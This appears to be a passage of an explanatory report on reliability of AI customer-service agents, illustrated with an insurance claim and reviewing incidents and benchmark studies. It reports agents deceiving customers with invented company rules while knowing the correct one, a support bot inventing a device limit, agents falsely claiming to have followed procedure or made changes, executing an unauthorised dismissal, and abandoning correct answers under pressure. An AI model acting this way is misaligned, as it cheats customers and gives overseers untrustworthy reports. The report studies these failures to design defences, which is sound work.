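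The damages were meant to put Moffatt in the position he would have been in without the false information. By the same reasoning, an insurer whose agent wrongly promised cover might owe the woman what she lost by relying on the promise, such as a builder's fee, but not necessarily the full cost of her kitchen.

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, had a clearer case of a support bot inventing a rule. In April 2025, some customers found that the program logged them out when they switched computers. One wrote to customer support, and an AI bot replied under the name "Sam" that each subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such rule. The customer posted the reply online, and others said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised, refunded the customer and said the company would label AI replies to support emails.

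Cursor accepted responsibility voluntarily, so its case sets no legal precedent. The harm spread well beyond the customer who asked, because others believed the rule and acted on it before the company could correct it.

### Agents that deny customers what they are owed

An agent may also give a false answer even when it has the right one. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested whether this happens when the truth costs the company money. The study has 112 cases in eight services, including refunds, security deposits and health insurance claims. In 64 cases the company owes the customer what she asks for, and in the other 48 it is right to refuse.

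1. The researchers gave the model the rule and the customer's record, and asked a neutral question, such as whether she was entitled to a refund. They counted only cases that the model got right, which rules out ignorance as the reason for a later denial.

2. The same model then served a simulated customer. Its private instructions gave it a business reason to prefer the outcome that was better for the company, such as keeping the money in-house. They did not tell it to deceive anyone.

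3. An LLM judge looked for false statements by the agent and had to support each finding with an exact quotation from the conversation.

Across 18 models, agents made false statements in about a quarter of the cases where the company owed the customer something. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 made none, Claude Opus 4.8 made them in at most 1.6 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 52 to 54 percent. When agents were explicitly instructed to deny the customer and give a false reason, the average rose to about 69 percent, but GPT-5.5 still made none.

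Most of the false statements involved an invented company rule. The share was 82 to 96 percent in every service except debt collection, counting both kinds of instructions. In the study's example, an agent refuses a refund by citing a made-up rule about opened packages. In the transcript alone, this looks the same as Cursor's invented device limit, but the log shows that the agent had already read the correct rule.

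Customers who trusted the agent were easier to mislead. With the 11 models that made the most false statements, distrustful customers detected 72 percent of those statements and trusting customers detected 32 percent. The customers were programs with a fixed tendency to check what the agent said, so these figures don't predict how real people would behave. The differences between models are better evidence because every model faced the same cases.

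A company may create this kind of incentive unintentionally, for instance by telling its agent to keep refund costs down. The company should test the agent with that instruction in place, on cases where the customer is clearly entitled to a refund.

### Comparing the remedies

The cheapest remedy is to require the agent to support each answer with a quote from the customer's own policy, and to have software check that the quote appears there word for word. This would catch the 48-hour deadline and Cursor's device limit, since no document contains either. If the agent also has to quote an exclusion whenever it denies cover, it can't treat a missing clause as an exclusion. But an agent can quote the limit and the deductible correctly and still apply them in the wrong order. Linking to the rule isn't enough either, since Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct rule and its answer still misled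 the customer.

Fixed answers work better for terms that customers often ask about or that can be interpreted in several ways. The insurer decides once what "sudden" means, and the agent gives everyone the same explanation. When Borkakoty and colleagues gave agents a single interpretation of each unclear clause, an LLM judge's rating of how well the agents followed the rules rose by a modest 0.26 on a five-point scale. But a fixed answer that is wrong or out of date will mislead every customer who asks.

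Written procedures seem to help mainly when search is poor. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without such procedures in the banking test. Of the tasks that only one of the two agents completed, the agent with procedures completed 63 percent when the agents had to search for documents, but only 42 percent when they already had the right ones. Over all conditions, the procedures did not raise the share of tasks completed.

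A company can also add to its stock of answers by recording corrections. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) ran each banking task four times. After each failure, they gave the agent the correct sequence of actions, which the agent turned into a stored rule. Over the four attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 39.7 percent of tasks with the stored rules and 24.8 percent without them. The authors sell the memory system they tested. The agents also repeated exactly the same tasks, so the gain would probably be smaller with customers whose problems only resemble earlier ones.

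The right way to prevent deductible errors is to calculate the payout in software. The insurer encodes the order in which each policy subtracts amounts, the agent enters the loss, and the program returns 5,000 dollars every time. *InsClaimBench* shows how much this could help. Kimi K2.6 made the right payout decision in 80 percent of cases, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 64 percent.

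Software can apply both exceptions and arithmetic. Simpson and colleagues, who sell a system for this, had a language model write the rules as code and a conventional program apply them. The program got all 20 of their hardest construction insurance cases right. So did GPT-5.4 in one configuration, while three other model configurations each got the same case wrong. The program's main advantage now is that its answers stay the same when a supplier updates its model. But if the insurer encodes a clause wrongly, the program will repeat the error on every claim that clause affects.

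It is best for an agent to decline to answer only when the documents don't settle the question. *LegalBench* allows for this by including "unclear" as a possible answer. An agent that declines too often is also unreliable, and Liu and colleagues counted it as an error when a chatbot withheld information the company allowed it to give.

This balance is hard to get right with instructions alone. When Simpson and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption separately in the spacecraft test, it wrongly rejected 4 cases instead of 7 but wrongly accepted 20, and its accuracy fell from 90 to 65 percent. It is safer for the insurer to list the questions that always go to a person.

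On the water-damage call, an agent could combine several of these remedies. It could quote the clauses on the limit and the deductible, give the insurer's standard explanation of "sudden", and use the calculator to tell the woman that she would get 5,000 dollars if the insurer accepted her claim. If she mentioned that the pipe had dripped for two days before it burst, the agent would tell her that a human representative would have to decide whether her policy covers the damage.

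## Checking what the customer says against the record

Suppose the woman with the burst pipe says her cover began on March 1, but the insurer's record gives a start date of March 15, the day after the pipe burst. The agent can go wrong by accepting her date when the record is right, or by relying on the record when she had been insured since March 1.

A test has to cover both believing false statements and rejecting true ones, because an agent can avoid either error by always making the other. For example, an agent that never believes customers would get full marks on a test made up only of false statements.

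Records are also much less reliable in a dispute than in general. Suppose 10,000 customers ask about their start date, and the insurer has it wrong for 100 of them, all of whom notice. Another 300 misremember a date that the insurer has right. The records are 99 percent accurate, but in the 400 cases where the customer and the record disagree, the record is wrong a quarter of the time. These figures are invented, but the effect is similar wherever customers rarely dispute correct records.

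### Who could know the answer

What the agent should do with a statement depends on who is in a position to know whether it is true.

| Statement | Who could know | How the agent checks | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My cover started on March 1" | The insurer, from its files | Looks up the date and the document it came from | Tells her the date on file, opens the claim with both dates and flags the difference |
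| "I came home and found water spraying from the pipe" | Only the customer | Asks open questions and invites photographs | Records her account in her own words, as her statement |
| "Your colleague promised to pay for a hotel" | The customer and the colleague | Searches the notes and recordings of earlier calls | Passes her account and the search result to a human representative |

The company has the start date on record, so the agent should look it up before discussing it. The date in the database usually comes from another document, such as an application or a confirmation email. If the dates in the two records differ, the agent may find the insurer's mistake before the customer has to prove it.

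No database can confirm or refute what the woman saw in her kitchen. If the agent demands proof on the phone, she may have none. If it records "pipe burst suddenly" as a fact, it has partly decided whether the damage is covered. Writing "Customer states that the pipe burst suddenly" leaves that decision to the human representative. The agent should also ask when she last saw the kitchen dry, rather than whether the leak was sudden, because the second question suggests the answer that gets her paid.

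Promises by earlier representatives are harder to check, because a representative may have made a promise without recording it. If the agent accepts every promise a caller reports, callers can invent them, but if it rejects them all, it may go back on something the company really said. Companies can be held to such statements, as Air Canada was when it had to pay for what its chatbot told a customer. The agent's own promises can also lead to disputes. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a simulation of complaint handling, the simulated customer is instructed to treat any clear promise by the agent as a commitment by the company. Real customers are likely to do the same, so the company should keep a searchable record of what its agent promises.

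### What a request takes for granted

Customers leave many of their assumptions unspoken. A customer who says "Cancel my order" assumes that he has only one order and that it hasn't shipped. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. Listeners normally accept presuppositions unless somebody objects. Zhao and colleagues argue that a search result can serve as the objection, if the agent looks for it and takes it into account.

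Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) explain language models' failure to challenge harmful beliefs as accommodation, which means going along with an unstated assumption. Their remedy is to start the model's reply with "Wait a minute" and let the model continue. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this with several models in five languages, using requests that contained a false statement and asked for study materials or academic papers. The models objected to false statements more often, but in some cases they also objected more often to true ones. A company that used this remedy would need to check how often its agent challenged honest customers.

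Zhao and colleagues propose a standard for when an agent may act. Each statement that the action depends on, spoken or unspoken, must meet one of three conditions:

1. The agent has looked, and what it found shows that the statement holds.
2. The agent has put the matter to the customer as an open question, and she has settled it or told the agent to go ahead anyway.
3. The agent tells the customer about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

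They define the first condition using two sets. Let σ be the set of situations that fit everything the agent has observed, and φ the set of situations in which the statement is true. If σ lies entirely inside φ, the agent's observations show that the statement is true. If the sets don't overlap, the observations show that it is false. Otherwise the observations don't settle the question, and the agent should look further or ask.

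What the look-up proves depends on how far the insurer trusts its own records. If the agent treats the file as certain, a start date of March 15 refutes the woman's statement. If the file may be wrong, the look-up shows only that the file contains that date, and the true start date is still unknown. Allowing for an error in the file is safer when a customer disputes it.

The second condition also needs a limit in customer service. A customer can decide which of her two reservations to cancel, but her "yes" doesn't establish when her cover began, and she can't authorise a payment that the company's rules forbid. Zhao and colleagues wrote their standard for agents that act for a user, whereas a service agent also acts for the company.

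### Statements that a record refutes

To test what agents do with false statements, Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 requests that each gave a reason for an action. One was "Cancel the order for Wei Zhang. It has not shipped." Others asked the agent to void an invoice because nobody had paid it, or to close an account because the customer had no unpaid bills. In half of the runs the reason was true. In the other half the record contained exactly one item that disproved it, such as a shipment. The researchers then repeated the test without the reasons.

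The table shows how often agents took the action when the search result gave a count of such items. It covers the 27 earlier agents that reliably acted when the statement was true.

| | Nothing in the record against it | One item in the record against it |
|---|---|---|
| User states the reason | 95% | 28% |
| User gives no reason | 83% | 67% |

Stating the reason made the agents much better at telling the two cases apart. They also opened the contradicting item more often, in 42 percent of runs, up from 13 percent. Apparently the agents treated a stated claim as something to check but rarely checked an assumption that nobody had mentioned.

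Zhao and colleagues don't count the 67 percent as errors, because a user who gave no reason had said nothing false. A company may count them, because cancelling an order that is already on a lorry causes the same trouble whether or not the customer said it hadn't shipped. The company can list what must be true before each kind of change to its records and have software check it. For example, the tool that opens a claim could always compare the date of the loss with the dates of cover, even if the customer doesn't mention them.

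Individual models varied widely around the averages. When the false reason was stated and the contradicting item was counted, Mistral Large 3 never took the action, while MiniMax M2.1 took it in 79 percent of runs. Llama 4 Scout opened the contradicting item in 8 of its 80 runs and still took the action in all eight.

The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, did far better. They acted every time the statement was true and never when it was false. For requests this simple, a company using a current model has little reason to worry that the agent will ignore a plain contradiction between the customer's statement and the record. However, each conversation in the test had only one request, and the record was always right.

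A false statement about a different record had the opposite effect on earlier agents. In the tests with two matching records, Zhao and colleagues added a sentence such as "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva", although the search had found two. The 18 agents that reliably acted when only one record matched went ahead in 78 percent of runs with the false sentence, up from 65 percent without it.

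GLM-4.7 changed its behaviour almost completely when the user said there was only one reservation. It opened the second reservation in 5 percent of runs, down from 79 percent, and went ahead in 95 percent, up from 9 percent. A few agents became more careful instead, and the rate of going ahead rose by an average of only 7 points across all 31 agents tested, which could be chance. The newest models read both reservations and never went ahead.

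Zhao and colleagues suggest that older agents check a statement against the record they are about to change, but trust what the user says about any other record. The two sets of tasks also differed in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, an older agent told "I haven't reported this pipe before" may be less likely to look for an earlier claim, and may open a second one for the same damage.

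### Confident suggestions and false premises

Customers also suggest wrong solutions to their problems, such as "You just need to reopen my old claim." *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (Waqas, Golthi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents follow such advice. It tested 11 models on 197 tasks that required several tool calls, with one sentence added to the user's message recommending a plausible but wrong operation. Models used that operation in 36.3 percent of cases when the sentence sounded confident and in 27.7 percent when it sounded unsure. The evidence was the same in both versions, so the difference came from tone.

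Waqas and colleagues also put false notes into the results that the software returned, to imitate a system that nobody had kept up to date. The models followed these notes in 27.8 percent of cases, about as often as they followed an unsure user, so agents should not treat everything in the company's own systems as true. Even in tasks that ended with the correct records, the models had followed the false note 14.5 percent of the time, and end-state scoring would miss all of these cases. The models had between 3 and 70 billion parameters and are now dated, so the percentages probably overstate the problem in current agents.

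Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Bench*, took tasks that models could normally complete and built a false premise into the instructions. Across seven models, the success rate fell by an average of 41 percent of its normal level in tasks on operating systems and databases, and by 34 percent in tasks that relied on outside services. GPT-5.2 dropped from 91 to 58 percent on the operating system and database tasks. When an instruction for those tasks had a false premise or lacked a necessary detail, the agents took a high-risk action without clarifying it first more than 70 percent of the time.

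Letting the agents ask questions helped in only one of the two settings. Qwen3's success rate on operating-system and database tasks with false premises rose from 51 to 69 percent when it could ask. In the tasks that used outside services, asking made results worse. Some agents stopped following the strict format required for tool calls once they had begun a conversation, and others gave up when they met technical errors they could have solved alone. The work of a service agent that uses a company's tools is more like the tasks that used outside services. An insurer should therefore test whether its agent can ask a question, receive an answer and then finish the job.

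Describing a situation to an agent also won't show an insurer whether the agent will stop to ask when it handles a real one. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) had ten models judge whether a proposed action needed the user's approval, then gave them some of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. All ten chose to ask less often when carrying out the tasks than when judging them, and in one model the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent.

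The three models that Pochampally tested did much better when a written rule settled the decision, getting it right at least 97 percent of the time. The insurer can therefore write a rule that when a date of loss falls outside the cover on file, the agent gives the customer both dates, opens the claim as disputed, and does not say whether the insurer will pay. An instruction such as "Use good judgment about conflicting information" leaves the agent to decide when a conflict is serious enough to mention.

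### Customers who insist

Many customers who are told that the record doesn't match what they said will repeat it. Repeating a start date, for example, adds no evidence that it's right, but language models often change their answers under this kind of pressure. Sometimes the change corrects a wrong answer.

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured how often four small open models gave up right answers and corrected wrong ones when a user questioned them. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, and the user then replied that the answer didn't seem right and asked whether the model was sure. With room for a full reply, Qwen3-4B gave up 13.6 percent of its right answers and corrected 43.2 percent of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 66 to about 72 percent. When Lee limited the reply to 96 tokens, or a few sentences, the model corrected only 12.3 percent of its wrong answers,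 and the gain in accuracy disappeared.

Whether a challenge helps depends on how often the agent was right to begin with. If a is the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that the agent corrects and k the share of right answers that it gives up, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak

The result is positive only if a is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B this threshold was 76 percent. An agent with the same rates that was right 95 percent of the time would gain about 2 points from corrections and lose about 13 from abandoned right answers. On a set of easier science questions, where the model abandoned far fewer right answers, the threshold was 93 percent, so an agent that was right 95 percent of the time would still lose slightly overall. A service agent will have different rates, but its owner can measure them and use the same formula.

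Making a model stubborn is a poor solution. When Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity so that it never gave up a right answer, the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8 to 1.5 percent. Telling the model not to change an answer without a reason made no measurable difference. Both experiments restricted the model's replies, and Lee found that the tendencies to give in and to correct mistakes are less closely linked when a model can reason at length.

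Whether an agent changes its answer depends more on what the customer proposes than on the fact that she objects. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when the user asked again. Further rounds of asking corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. When the user supplied the correct answer, the model accepted it in 75 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the wording, but it also abandoned many right answers when the user proposed a plausible wrong one. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models accept an objection more readily when it comes with reasoning, even incorrect reasoning, so a customer's reasons don't protect against this error.

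After a bare objection, Lee's models corrected many errors and Tran's corrected almost none. Tran's users asked for brief answers to factual questions, so the models had little room to reason, and reasoning may not help if the model never learned the fact. An agent can't reason its way to the date the woman's cover began, for example, so it needs another document. Tran found that a retrieved sentence corrected 67 to 76 percent of the repeated errors when it contained the answer, and no more than 16 percent when it didn't.

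When the woman objects, the agent should therefore look once more for records it hasn't read, such as the confirmation email or the first payment. If it finds nothing new, it should keep to its account of the record, tell her what evidence would change the result, and offer her a human representative. It should respond the same way to polite and angry objections, because otherwise customers who shout will get better terms.

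All three studies used general questions, not customer accounts. There seems to be no published test of how a service agent responds when a customer repeats a false statement over several turns, or of how often an agent rejects a true correction. An insurer could build such a test from pairs of cases that begin identically, with the customer disputing the start date and the file showing March 15. A search then turns up a confirmation email that gives the date as March 1 in the first case and March 15 in the second. The agent should flag the file as wrong in the first case and keep to it in the second, however often the customer insists.

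### Wording a correction

A correct answer can still leave the customer with the wrong idea. *Pushback in a Haystack* tested this with 300 speakers of English, German and Chinese, who rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Among English and German speakers, only replies that plainly said the statement was false reliably changed their minds. English speakers rated the statement inaccurate 46.7 percent of the time after a plain refutation, compared with 28.7 percent after an indirect one, such as a remark that the idea is an oversimplification.

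Even the plain version left more than half of the ratings uncorrected. Length was probably one reason, because the models' replies averaged about 47 lines and only two or three of those lines challenged the statement. Models also mixed objections with praise or agreement in 29 percent of replies, usually with the agreement first. Among Chinese speakers, however, only replies that combined agreement with an indirect objection significantly changed ratings. The statements came from academic subjects, so these results don't transfer directly to an insurance call, but a company should at least test its wording in each language it serves.

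The agent on the water-damage call has a further difficulty, because it doesn't know that the woman is wrong. It can be plain about what the file shows without telling her that she is mistaken:

"Our file shows that your cover started on March 15, not March 1. The March 15 date comes from the policy schedule we sent you on March 12. If you send us an email or a receipt with an earlier date, a claims handler will compare it with the schedule. I have opened your claim and noted both dates."

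The agent states the contradiction first so that she won't miss it. It names the source to help her find any mistake, since she may remember that the March 12 schedule replaced an earlier version. In the third sentence, it explains how to dispute the record and what evidence would count. In the last, it reports what it has done, once the software has confirmed it.

Some agents already write parts of such a message unprompted. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3 Coder Next told a user that an account was "currently assigned to 1 project, not zero as mentioned". Claude Opus 5.5 told another user that it hadn't cancelled anything yet, that there were two reservations and that cancelling would be permanent, and asked which reservation the user meant.

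The agent must be careful when naming a source. If the file contains an earlier report of a leak at the same sink, the agent can tell the woman the date of the report and ask her about it, but the name of the neighbour who made it may be confidential.

If her email does show March 1, the insurer has to correct the start date in her file, not just add a note to this claim. Otherwise the next agent to open the file will find the wrong date, and she will have to prove it wrong again.

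## Changing records and paying money under the company's rules

Suppose a claims handler has approved a payment of 5,000 dollars for the burst pipe, and the woman phones again to have the money sent. The insurer's rules let the agent release a payment that a claims handler has approved, but only to the bank account on file. Until now, the insurer could fix most of the agent's mistakes by correcting a file or calling her back. If the agent sends the money to the wrong person, the insurer may never recover it.

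### The steps of a safe write

Microsoft's *An open-source benchmark that measures what memory does for AI agents* gives the usual order for changing a booking: look it up, check that the customer is eligible, check the rules, calculate any fees, get her confirmation, and only then make the change. Two more steps should follow the change, a check that it worked and a report to the customer. For the woman's payment, the agent would go through these steps:

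1. It makes the required checks. It confirms that the software has marked her as verified for payments, then opens the claim to see who approved the payment and whether the money has already gone out. It fails here if it skips a look-up because nothing in the conversation suggests a problem.

2. It decides whether the rules allow the payment (eligibility). It can fail by ignoring what it has just found, for example that the approval is missing. It can also let a senior-sounding request displace the rule, such as a note in the file from a regional manager who has no authority over claims.

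3. It gets her explicit consent. It tells her the amount and the last digits of the account, and waits for a clear yes. It fails if it counts a "yes" that she gave to another question, or changes a detail after she has agreed.

4. It makes the tool call. It can fail by entering the wrong amount, choosing the wrong claim or paying twice.

5. It checks the result by reading the claim again. It fails if it takes an error message or a timeout for success.

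6. It tells her what the record now shows. It fails if it says the money is on its way when no payment exists, and she may then wait a week before she calls again.

The telecom company's written rules in τ²-bench set a similar order of steps for overdue bills, and *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) breaks them down rule by rule. The agent must first check that the bill is overdue, because the company's software doesn't. It then sends a payment request, waits for the customer to accept it and takes the payment. It must confirm that the bill's status has changed to "paid" before telling the customer that she has paid.

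Agents often reach the right result without following the required steps. Only 35 percent of GPT-5.4's successful telecom runs met every requirement about procedure and order. *POLICYGUARD*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), found that GPT-5.4 skipped a required look-up before 34 percent of its writes on airline tasks. End-state scoring doesn't detect a skipped look-up when the record would have allowed the change anyway, but the same omission causes harm on a later call where the record would have ruled the change out.

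### Following a long handbook

The rules in these tests are only a few pages long, and real companies often have far more. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026), from Surge AI, which supplies tests to AI developers, tested whether agents could do routine work under a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Experts adapted real procedures from finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing into ten handbooks. For each of the 65 tasks, the team changed details such as who may approve a payment or how long a document stays valid, so that an agent had to read the version it was given.

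The requests are short and ordinary, such as dealing with the day's unread emails according to the handbook. The agent has 82 tools for files, email, chat, calendars, support tickets and an online shop, and it makes about 30 tool calls per task. A program then checks an average of 13 conditions, and the run fails if any of them is not met. More than a quarter of the conditions concern things the agent must not do.

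In July 2026, the best agent, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2 percent of runs. The best model from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 23.5 percent. The best score a month earlier was 21.9 percent, so newer models may well have done better since.

Agents often came close to passing. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one failed condition per run, the score of Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 22 to about 46 percent. But the condition that an agent missed was frequently an approval, a hold or a limit on what it could touch. An insurer would not consider a payment mostly correct if the agent had failed to obtain the required approval. Under strict scoring, one badly written condition would also fail every run of a task, so the team revised the conditions after repeated trial runs to prevent this.

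HANDBOOK.md tests office work, not customer calls. There is no simulated customer, and the agent is told not to ask for clarification, whereas an insurer's agent can ask the woman a question or pass her to a human representative. The score therefore doesn't predict how many calls a service agent would get wrong. The failed runs are more useful, because their mistakes could occur in any job where an agent must apply a written rule before it acts.

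### Checks that agents skip, ignore or overrule

One task involved asking a health insurer to approve a drug. The handbook required the agent to stop if the laboratory results were more than six months old. The result on file was one day too old, and the date was in the file's name. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the file, then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly.

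In a finance task, Claude Opus 4.8 checked who had written an approval but still accepted it wrongly. Certain accounting items above 5,000 dollars needed a manager's approval in a particular chat channel. The approval message for one item of 7,500 dollars came from the junior analyst who had spent the money. The agent found the message and looked up five staff members to establish the writer's role, but in its reasoning it then confused the analyst with the finance controller and cleared the item. It later assured the controller that every item over 5,000 dollars had an approval on record.

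In the third case, the agent followed a plausible request that broke a standing rule. A handbook named the only two people who could authorise a dismissal. A vice president who was not one of them emailed an order to dismiss an employee at once. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in all the examined runs. It revoked the employee's access, requested the final pay and announced the departure to colleagues. In one run, at its highest reasoning setting, it searched for written authorisation from the two named people, found none and went ahead anyway.

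The email in that task was an ordinary message from a senior colleague who lacked the authority to give the order, not an attack on the agent. An insurer's files contain plenty of similar messages. A regional manager may sincerely write "please pay this customer today", but the agent should still wait for the claims handler.

The highest reasoning setting raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 3 points, left GPT-5.5's unchanged and lowered GLM 5.2's by 2.7. In the finance task, Claude Opus 4.8 had already found every fact it needed, and the extra reasoning caused the mistake.

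### Higher scores on shorter tasks

Agents do much better in a test from Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 agents on 555 tasks in nine areas of business, including retail, payments, travel and customer support. As in HANDBOOK.md, an agent had to meet every condition of a task to pass it. Each agent passed between 64 and 84 percent of the tasks.

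Both benchmarks tested some of the same models, so better models can't be the reason for the difference in scores. GPT-5.5, for example, passed 81 percent of the tasks in CRM-Agent-Bench but 21.5 percent of the runs in HANDBOOK.md.

One cause of the gap is the number of conditions per task, which is about five in CRM-Agent-Bench and 13 in HANDBOOK.md. If an agent meets any one condition 92 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will meet all of five conditions 66 percent of the time and all of 13 only 34 percent of the time. This comparison is rough because the conditions in the two tests aren't equally hard, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from having more conditions to meet.

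The Salesforce agents also had less to search through. At each turn, a classifier chose one kind of work, such as making a transfer, and the agent received only the instructions and tools for that work. The HANDBOOK.md agents had to find the relevant clauses in a long document and choose among 82 tools. The Salesforce tasks were also shorter, averaging two to eight tool calls, and the agents could ask a simulated customer for missing details.

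The results for customer support, the hardest of the nine areas, matter more to an insurer. The 16 agents passed an average of 56 percent of its tasks, and the best passed 68 percent. They averaged 77 percent on travel, the next-hardest area.

Scores fell a little further when agents had to pass the same task in every round. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the leading agent, averaged 85.5 percent over three rounds and passed 78.2 percent of tasks in all three.

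Some tasks included prohibitions, such as not calling a certain tool or not changing another customer's record. Agents respected all the prohibitions in 91 percent of runs on these tasks but met every condition in only 67 percent. They failed more often by leaving permitted work undone or doing it wrongly than by doing something forbidden. The 91 percent overstates how well agents obey prohibitions, because an agent that does nothing breaks none, and sometimes the classifier had not given the agent the forbidden tool.

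### Reports that disagree with the database

Banerjee and colleagues scored four of the Salesforce agents in two ways: on their replies to the customer alone, and on all conditions. Success rates were 10.5 to 11 percentage points higher when only the replies counted.

In one of their examples, a customer bought something for 15.50 dollars. The agent called the right tools in the right order and replied suitably, but it had put the purchase through twice. The error showed only in the customer's loyalty points balance, which was 310 instead of 155. Similarly, if the woman's insurer checked only that its agent had made a payment and told her so, it would miss a second transfer of 5,000 dollars.

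An agent can also report a change it never made. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* illustrates this with a traveller who wants a quiet hotel room. The agent asks for the booking reference, looks up the reservation and says it has added the request. But the field for special requests is still empty, and the traveller finds out on arrival.

ThinkingBox is a test environment that uses end-state scoring. Its 507 tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of support for employees. In a typical insurance task, the agent verifies the customer's policy and the accident details, collects any missing information and opens or updates a claim. It must not change the customer's cover unless the rules allow it.

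Microsoft examined the failed runs of 12 models and assigned each run one main cause. On average, 77.5 percent of failures began with a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful look-up from which the agent did not recover. In 12.1 percent the agent made the wrong change, and in 2.5 percent it looked things up but never attempted the change. Only 7.9 percent were mainly caused by a poor or premature final reply. Better wording would therefore fix few of these failures, and agents mainly need to be taught how to recover from tool errors and similar setbacks.

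A model's retail score is a poor guide to its performance in car insurance. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 75 percent of retail attempts but 15 percent of car insurance attempts, while GPT-5.4 completed 76 percent in retail and 63 percent in car insurance.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) later tested 18 models, including stronger ones, running each model 20 times on every task. Claude Opus 5 did best. It got 66.5 percent of attempts right and succeeded on all 20 attempts for 47.5 percent of tasks, a measure called pass^20. Kimi-K3 got 57.4 percent of attempts right, but its pass^20 was only 17.6 percent. Many of the failed runs ended normally after the agent made changes that the software accepted as valid, so a company that looks for crashes and error messages will not find them.

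### Rules in the prompt or one step at a time

Putting the rules in the agent's standing instructions is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to update, but the agent may still break them. GPT-5.4 had the airline's rules in front of it throughout and still made many changes to records without a required look-up. Presenting the rules more clearly doesn't reliably help either. Kang and colleagues turned each company's rules into a flowchart and gave it to the agent. The agent's pass^4 rose from 46 to 48 percent in airline tasks and from 25 to 32.5 percent in telecom, but fell from 57.5 to 35 percent in retail.

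The stepwise design that Balaji and colleagues tested in JourneyBench, their customer-support test, keeps the flowchart outside the model, in software. The overall gain with GPT-4o came entirely from conversations in which something went wrong:

| Score with GPT-4o | All rules at once | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| A tool fails | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| The customer lacks a detail | 0.31 | 0.53 |

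When a tool fails, the agent should stop instead of making the calls that depend on it. When given all the rules at once, it often carried on as though the tool had worked. In the stepwise design, the software shows the agent the next step only after accepting the result of the last one. An insurer's agent therefore couldn't reach the payment step if it had failed to look up the approval.

The stepwise design didn't eliminate invented details. Agents sometimes copied an example value from a tool's description instead of using the customer's own, such as entering a credit score of 700 when the customer had said 720. Engineers can reduce this risk by writing descriptions with example values that no real customer could have.

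Newer models may need less direction than GPT-4o. G2, a marketplace for business software, reports scores at least 20 percent higher for products in which the agent works directly from the rules and tools than for products that send everything through the supplier's own workflow builder. Step-by-step control probably suits a payment, where the order matters, better than a general enquiry, where the customer may jump between topics.

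### A second model as verifier

PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide, both by Kang and colleagues, use a second model to check the agent. When the agent tries to change a record, PolicyGuard reviews the conversation, the company rules and a checklist for that kind of change. It then either allows the call or blocks it and shows the agent what is missing. PolicyGuide acts earlier, each time the customer speaks, by locating the request on a flowchart and giving the agent the next step.

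The table shows pass^4 with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. It includes ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns company rules into code. The researchers tested ToolGuard only on airline tasks.

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| ToolGuard | 52.0% | – | – |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

Both verifiers' gains in retail are small enough to be due to chance. PolicyGuide's large gain in telecom fits its design, because more than half of the telecom company's rules require steps in a particular order. Many of those steps are instructions to the customer, so a guard that runs only when the agent changes a record never checks them.

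In the airline tasks, PolicyGuard mainly improved refusals. With it, GPT-5.4 correctly refused on all four attempts in all 24 tasks that called for a refusal, up from 75 percent of them. In the 26 tasks that called for a permitted change to a record, the share it completed correctly on all four attempts (pass^4) stayed at 19 percent. PolicyGuide raised that share to 35 percent, but the agent got slightly fewer refusals right than with PolicyGuard.

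Stronger agents gained less from the verifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72 percent on the airline tasks without a verifier and 78 percent with either one. The researchers designed both verifiers and ran the comparison themselves, so an insurer should repeat the test with its own rules and a current model.

The verifier needs access to the conversation. When Kang and colleagues removed the dialogue and left only the tool calls and results, none of the 104 runs that called for a write succeeded, because the verifier could no longer check whether the customer had agreed. One of the guards that Im tested similarly failed in part because it worked from a shortened summary. A separate verifier also helps. When the agent reviewed its own writes with the same rules and checklist, its pass^4 rose only from 46 to 50 percent.

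Both verifiers make customers wait. PolicyGuard's check took a median of 8 seconds with GPT-5.4, 11 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 19 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A customer will probably accept 8 seconds of silence once, before a payment. A smaller verifier cut the delay to under 3 seconds but halved the improvement, to 6 points. With GPT-5.4, the check cost about a cent per conversation.

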